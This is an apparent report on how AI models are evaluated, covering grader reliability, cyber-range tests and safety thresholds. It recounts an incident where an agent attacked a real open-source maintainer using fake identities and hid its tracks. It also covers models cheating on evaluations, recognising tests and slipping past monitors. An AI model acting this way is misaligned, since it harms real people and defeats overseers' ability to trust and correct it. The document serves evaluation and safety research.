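The models had some of the same weaknesses as in the shadow evaluations. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An AI classifier found no entirely new components in 540 of the models' final solutions. It found none in the experts' solutions either, so the tasks may not have called for one.

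The choice of measure also affects how fast progress seems. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. A measure of how good their final results are, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

### How often experts agree

An expert's verdict is less useful if another expert would have given a different one. In 2014, NeurIPS tested how consistent its peer review was by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

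The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give the results:

| Decision | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers. If both had accepted papers at random at their average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Disagreement was thus only about a third lower with reviews than expected by chance. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

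More recent results are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another large conference, to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were 20% to 25%, with no clear trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9% for a case where the 2021 experiment had found 26.6%.

A single reviewer is less reliable than a committee. In 2021, the two committees' average scores before discussion had a correlation of 0.575. If each average came from *k* independent reviewers, the expected correlation between two individual reviewers is

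*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

where *R* is the correlation between committees. With four reviewers per committee, about the usual number, *r* is 0.575/2.275, or 0.25. Each paper in the shadow evaluations received a single overall score, so one would normally want several more opinions before relying on it.

People who know the work well can still disagree about it. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked coauthors to rank their joint papers, the coauthors disagreed roughly a third of the time. The two committees also differed on which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

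Experts may still be better at recognising bad work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. This is a reason to take very low scores more seriously than small differences near the top. A rejection alone is weaker evidence. When two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, each accepted about 15% of those the other had rejected, compared with 23% of all papers.

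Graders can also agree and be wrong. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but learn nothing about quality. Reviewers seldom get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, so they may share a mistake for years. Anthropic built TASTE, a separate benchmark of judgements about research proposals, from cases where experienced researchers agreed. This makes the answer key more dependable but leaves out proposals that divide experts, some of which may be the most original.

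### Choosing a grader

Testers can choose a grader by asking how much an expert can specify before seeing the work:

- If a program can check the answer, use automatic scoring.
- If experts can state the conditions for success in advance, have them write a rubric.
- If experts can recognise quality only when they see it, have them read the work.

Grading a single task may require a program, a rubric and an expert's judgment. For a report on falling sales, a program can check the totals. A manager can write a rubric that requires an explanation, supported by data, for every region where sales fell by more than 10%. But the manager has to read the report to decide whether the explanations are convincing. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first, so that experts don't spend time on reports with the wrong totals.

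Each method needs its own safeguards. If scoring is automatic, someone should read a sample of the logs, because an agent may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks. If a judge uses a rubric, experts should independently mark a sample of the same work, including some good work to check whether the judge fails work that deserves to pass. If experts read the work, testers should use several of them, hide who or what produced each piece, and mix in human work of known quality.

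Organisations that already judge human work can provide some of the expert grading. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students'. It suggests doing the same with law reviews and short-story contests. But a developer could submit hundreds of AI-written papers to a conference and mention only the few that were accepted. Kirgis and colleagues give this as one reason for not relying on conference reviews. Testers could avoid the problem by announcing every submission in advance.

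Experts' time is the main limit on this kind of grading, but they can add some of what they notice to the next rubric. In the App Store trial, requiring every phone number on a form to be real would have caught the agent's mistake, but nobody thought to include this requirement until someone had read the logs. A program could check the numbers against the owner's details.

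## Safety testing for known hazards and for unforeseen behaviour

The invented phone number in the App Store trial was a small fault that nobody had thought to check for. Safety testers have the same problem, with more at stake. They can list some dangers in advance, such as the ability to break into computer networks, and measure how close a model comes to each one. But they also need to find harmful behaviour that nobody has listed, which tests for the listed dangers may miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, did both in 2026, although it had planned only the first.

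### Measuring a listed danger

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, and counting steps let the testers measure its progress even when it failed.

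AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and has separate areas for office work, administration and research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and the designers did not plant any weaknesses. An agent starts on a connected computer with no login details, and has to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research area's main administrator account.

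In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that both models succeeded in every completed run. The table combines Help Net Security's figures with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
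| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, as with the 12 rare hotel requests. That limit applies only to further runs on the same network. All 23 successful runs attacked Zero Energy, so they show little about how results would vary between networks.

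Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach internal services without first breaking in.

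Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had none of the neglected old systems that many real companies keep. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks unaided.

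AISI treats the result as a minimum, since a better harness, a larger budget or human help might improve it. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that the model cannot break in. This complicates safety decisions, because developers usually need evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous before they release it. A fixed test can supply that evidence only while models fail it even when testers have tried hard to help them succeed.

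Testers who want earlier warning can grade tasks by difficulty and track how models do at each grade, but the grades have to match how hard the tasks actually are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so those three labels did not track difficulty for that model. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, but more of the hard ones (39%) than the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any in the top grade, "elite". The comparison between models is still useful, because GPT-6 Astra did better in all three lower grades.

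Zero Energy also shows that testers can measure a known danger without foreseeing how it will arise. AISI specified the outcome, which was control of one account, but not the route to it. The models found routes that the designers had not planned, including one through the misconfigured router. The scoring rule counted them all, which was possible only because each ended in control of that account.

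### An attack on real people

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two other cyber ranges. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing website GitHub. It had created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

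The agent had considered the risk. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes AISI's technical report, which records that the model at first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm. The model wavered over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that "This is happening on real GitHub", and carried on.

AISI reviewed every run and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The 21% of runs in which Mythos 5 took such actions is not a reliable estimate of how often it behaves this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found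 and used the accounts it had left behind.

A program that checked only whether the agent found the data would have recorded none of this. AISI learned of it through general security monitoring, followed by automated log scans and expert review.

Whether the behaviour was unforeseen depends on how broadly one describes it. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated agents using the internet to act against real people, but it already knew that models broke the limits of a task. Six days before the discovery, Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported on an AISI study in which all five models tested cheated. In a test that turned out to be impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and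 had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

Task difficulty also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break limits. But in other runs the agent went outside its scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so difficulty does not fully explain the behaviour.

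AISI is restricting which internet connections its cyber ranges allow and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Neither remedy requires anyone to predict the next kind of misconduct. Like the symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants, a block on unnecessary connections works whatever the cause of the problem.

### Replaying the incident

AISI (2026) replayed the incident in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary to avoid running out of memory. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was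 a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

They let the model continue the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its commands. Separately, again starting from each version, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

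With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, from which it could have worked out that the attack was prohibited, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, telling agents about a changed condition recovered most of their lost performance. The difference may be that learning a folder is read-only helps an agent finish its task, whereas learning that the target is a real person gives it a reason to abandon its plan. An agent that adapts well to new obstacles may therefore still respond badly to new reasons to stop. It would score well on a test of ability, which might never reveal this weakness.

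Most of the other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the mismatch between words and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued from evidence that supported neither answer. For example, 90% of its responses cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of them for the view that the maintainer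 was simulated. This is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so mistaken arguments would tend to support that view anyway. A replay in which the maintainer was part of the test would show whether the model also makes bad arguments that the maintainer is real.

The replays also began when the model was about to submit the code, so they show only whether it would stop an attack. To find out whether a model would start one, the researchers used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

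| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
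| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the reasons they gave suggest different risks. If GPT-5.5 did not attack mainly because an attack looked too hard, a more capable successor might attempt one. A test that is too hard can fail to reveal a harmful inclination, as it can a lack of adaptability. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs before they reached the length limit.

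With these 100 scenarios, AISI has moved a behaviour that was first found by surprise from the unknown hazards to the known ones, in ISO 21448's terms. But the scenarios all involve hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other settings. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents".

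### Why safe conduct may not carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and respect limits, then test whether they do. Both the training and the tests can cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use. Mythos 5 answered a direct question correctly but did the wrong thing in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to the direct question than to the long task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

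In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks in which it learned to cheat the grader. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. More varied safety training was an effective remedy, just as more varied tasks had helped Singh and colleagues' small model to adapt.

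A second reason is that a test may not include the pressure that leads to misconduct. Most tasks have a permitted solution, so an agent that would break the rules only if it couldn't succeed otherwise will pass. Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of the behaviour that later appeared in hacking tests. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including one with no permitted solution.

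Anthropic had found four incidents of its own, all in tests by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This false assumption made the situation novel to Claude. An agent in that position can do harm without intending to, so safe conduct depends on whether it notices evidence that its instructions are wrong.

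Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence about harm that reaches the internet, but the first scan would have missed misconduct that left no such sign.

An agent's reasoning may also mislead automated monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed one of the four incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic said its internal systems would have caught the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. Even if both are true, monitoring that catches one case and misses another is hard to rely on in a situation nobody has seen.

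### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, how consistently it behaves whether or not it recognises the test. A highly aware model could still be safe if it were also invariant.

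A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the test overstate the danger. If it believes it is being judged, it may behave better than usual, which would make the test understate the danger.

AISI's results show both problems. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be in real use. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test. Newer Claude models did so much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

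Models' awareness of being tested has continued to rise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. If testers ran such a model 300 times and saw no misconduct, only 12 of those runs would show how it behaves when it does not consider that it might be in a test. Its failure rate in that situation could again be as high as 22%. The other 288 runs may still be informative, since a model that considers the possibility may dismiss it or behave no differently.

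Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which is whether awareness of being tested shaped a particular choice. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge does the scoring. The judge found this effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers cannot correct the other results for test awareness using the 43% alone.

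Testers could estimate the effect by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how much they look like tests, as Singh and colleagues compared base tasks with their variants. The pairs would have to be closely matched, and a capable model may detect clues the testers missed.

Testers also cannot dismiss misconduct just because the model said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its staff's real use of its models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model calls the situation unreal.

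### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

Developers set thresholds in advance for deciding from test results whether to train, use or release a model, but applying them takes judgement. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. No test score determines what counts as "many" or "new". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution and strengthened its safeguards.

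Other thresholds are vaguer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by impression. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on biological scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. thezvi agrees but wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed its decision. Without such a statement, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without ever being judged to cross the threshold.

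Evaluators have to rely entirely on judgement when the tests are too easy for a model. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy in earlier models. The company then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague, and they said no. The researchers knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product.

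An outside review avoids part of that conflict. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

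If models are judged safe because their abilities are limited, that judgement needs revising whenever those abilities grow. AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that they can grow faster than testers expect. The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

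METR's doubts about its own methods are consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which include practice and feedback. Nobody has had practice at predicting catastrophes caused by AI, and a reviewer who wrongly calls a risk low may not find out until it is too late. A reviewer can still judge whether the evidence supports a claim, which is a more familiar task than estimating the chance of a disaster.

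### Fixed lists and discretion

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to run up-to-date evaluations of specified risks and to include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. In the US, the standards agency NIST published draft guidance in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers only automated benchmarks, and advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before choosing one.

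A fixed list of tests lets outsiders compare models, as AISI did when it tested three OpenAI models on the same network. It is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a developer ran a required test and what the result was. A developer that wants to release a model will find it harder to explain away a bad score if the limit was written down before the test.

One reply is that developers can manipulate a list too, by training on tasks like those in the test or by writing thresholds so loosely that no score would clearly exceed them. Lists also go out of date, and new tests are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work, and a new model might solve the tasks soon afterwards. Keeping tests private and replacing them regularly reduces these problems but adds to the expense.

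The main argument for giving testers discretion is that no checklist in use in July 2026 would have caught an agent posing as several people to deceive a programmer. Staff found it because they were free to investigate something odd. Experts can also recognise when a low score reflects a broken test, or when a model passed because it detected that it was being observed.

However, experts may overlook or excuse problems, and they often disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did about which papers raised ethical concerns. Discretion is also most convenient for a developer under pressure to release a model, because the developer can nearly always find a reason to discount a worrying result. Independent reviewers with access to unpublished evidence can partly address these problems, but only if the developer has to respond to their findings.

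The two sides disagree more about who may overrule a test than about how to find dangers. A regulator could let reviewers add restrictions to a model that has passed every listed test, but not waive a test that it has failed. Research on formulas suggests that expert reviewers would see too many exceptions, but under this arrangement their mistakes would mostly cause delays. A delay is a real loss when a model is useful, but it is usually easier to reverse than a dangerous release. Faulty tests would need a separate remedy, such as an independent group that repairs the test and runs it again. The regulator could also require reviewers to give a specific reason for each restriction, which testers could check and, if it proved sound, turn into a listed test.
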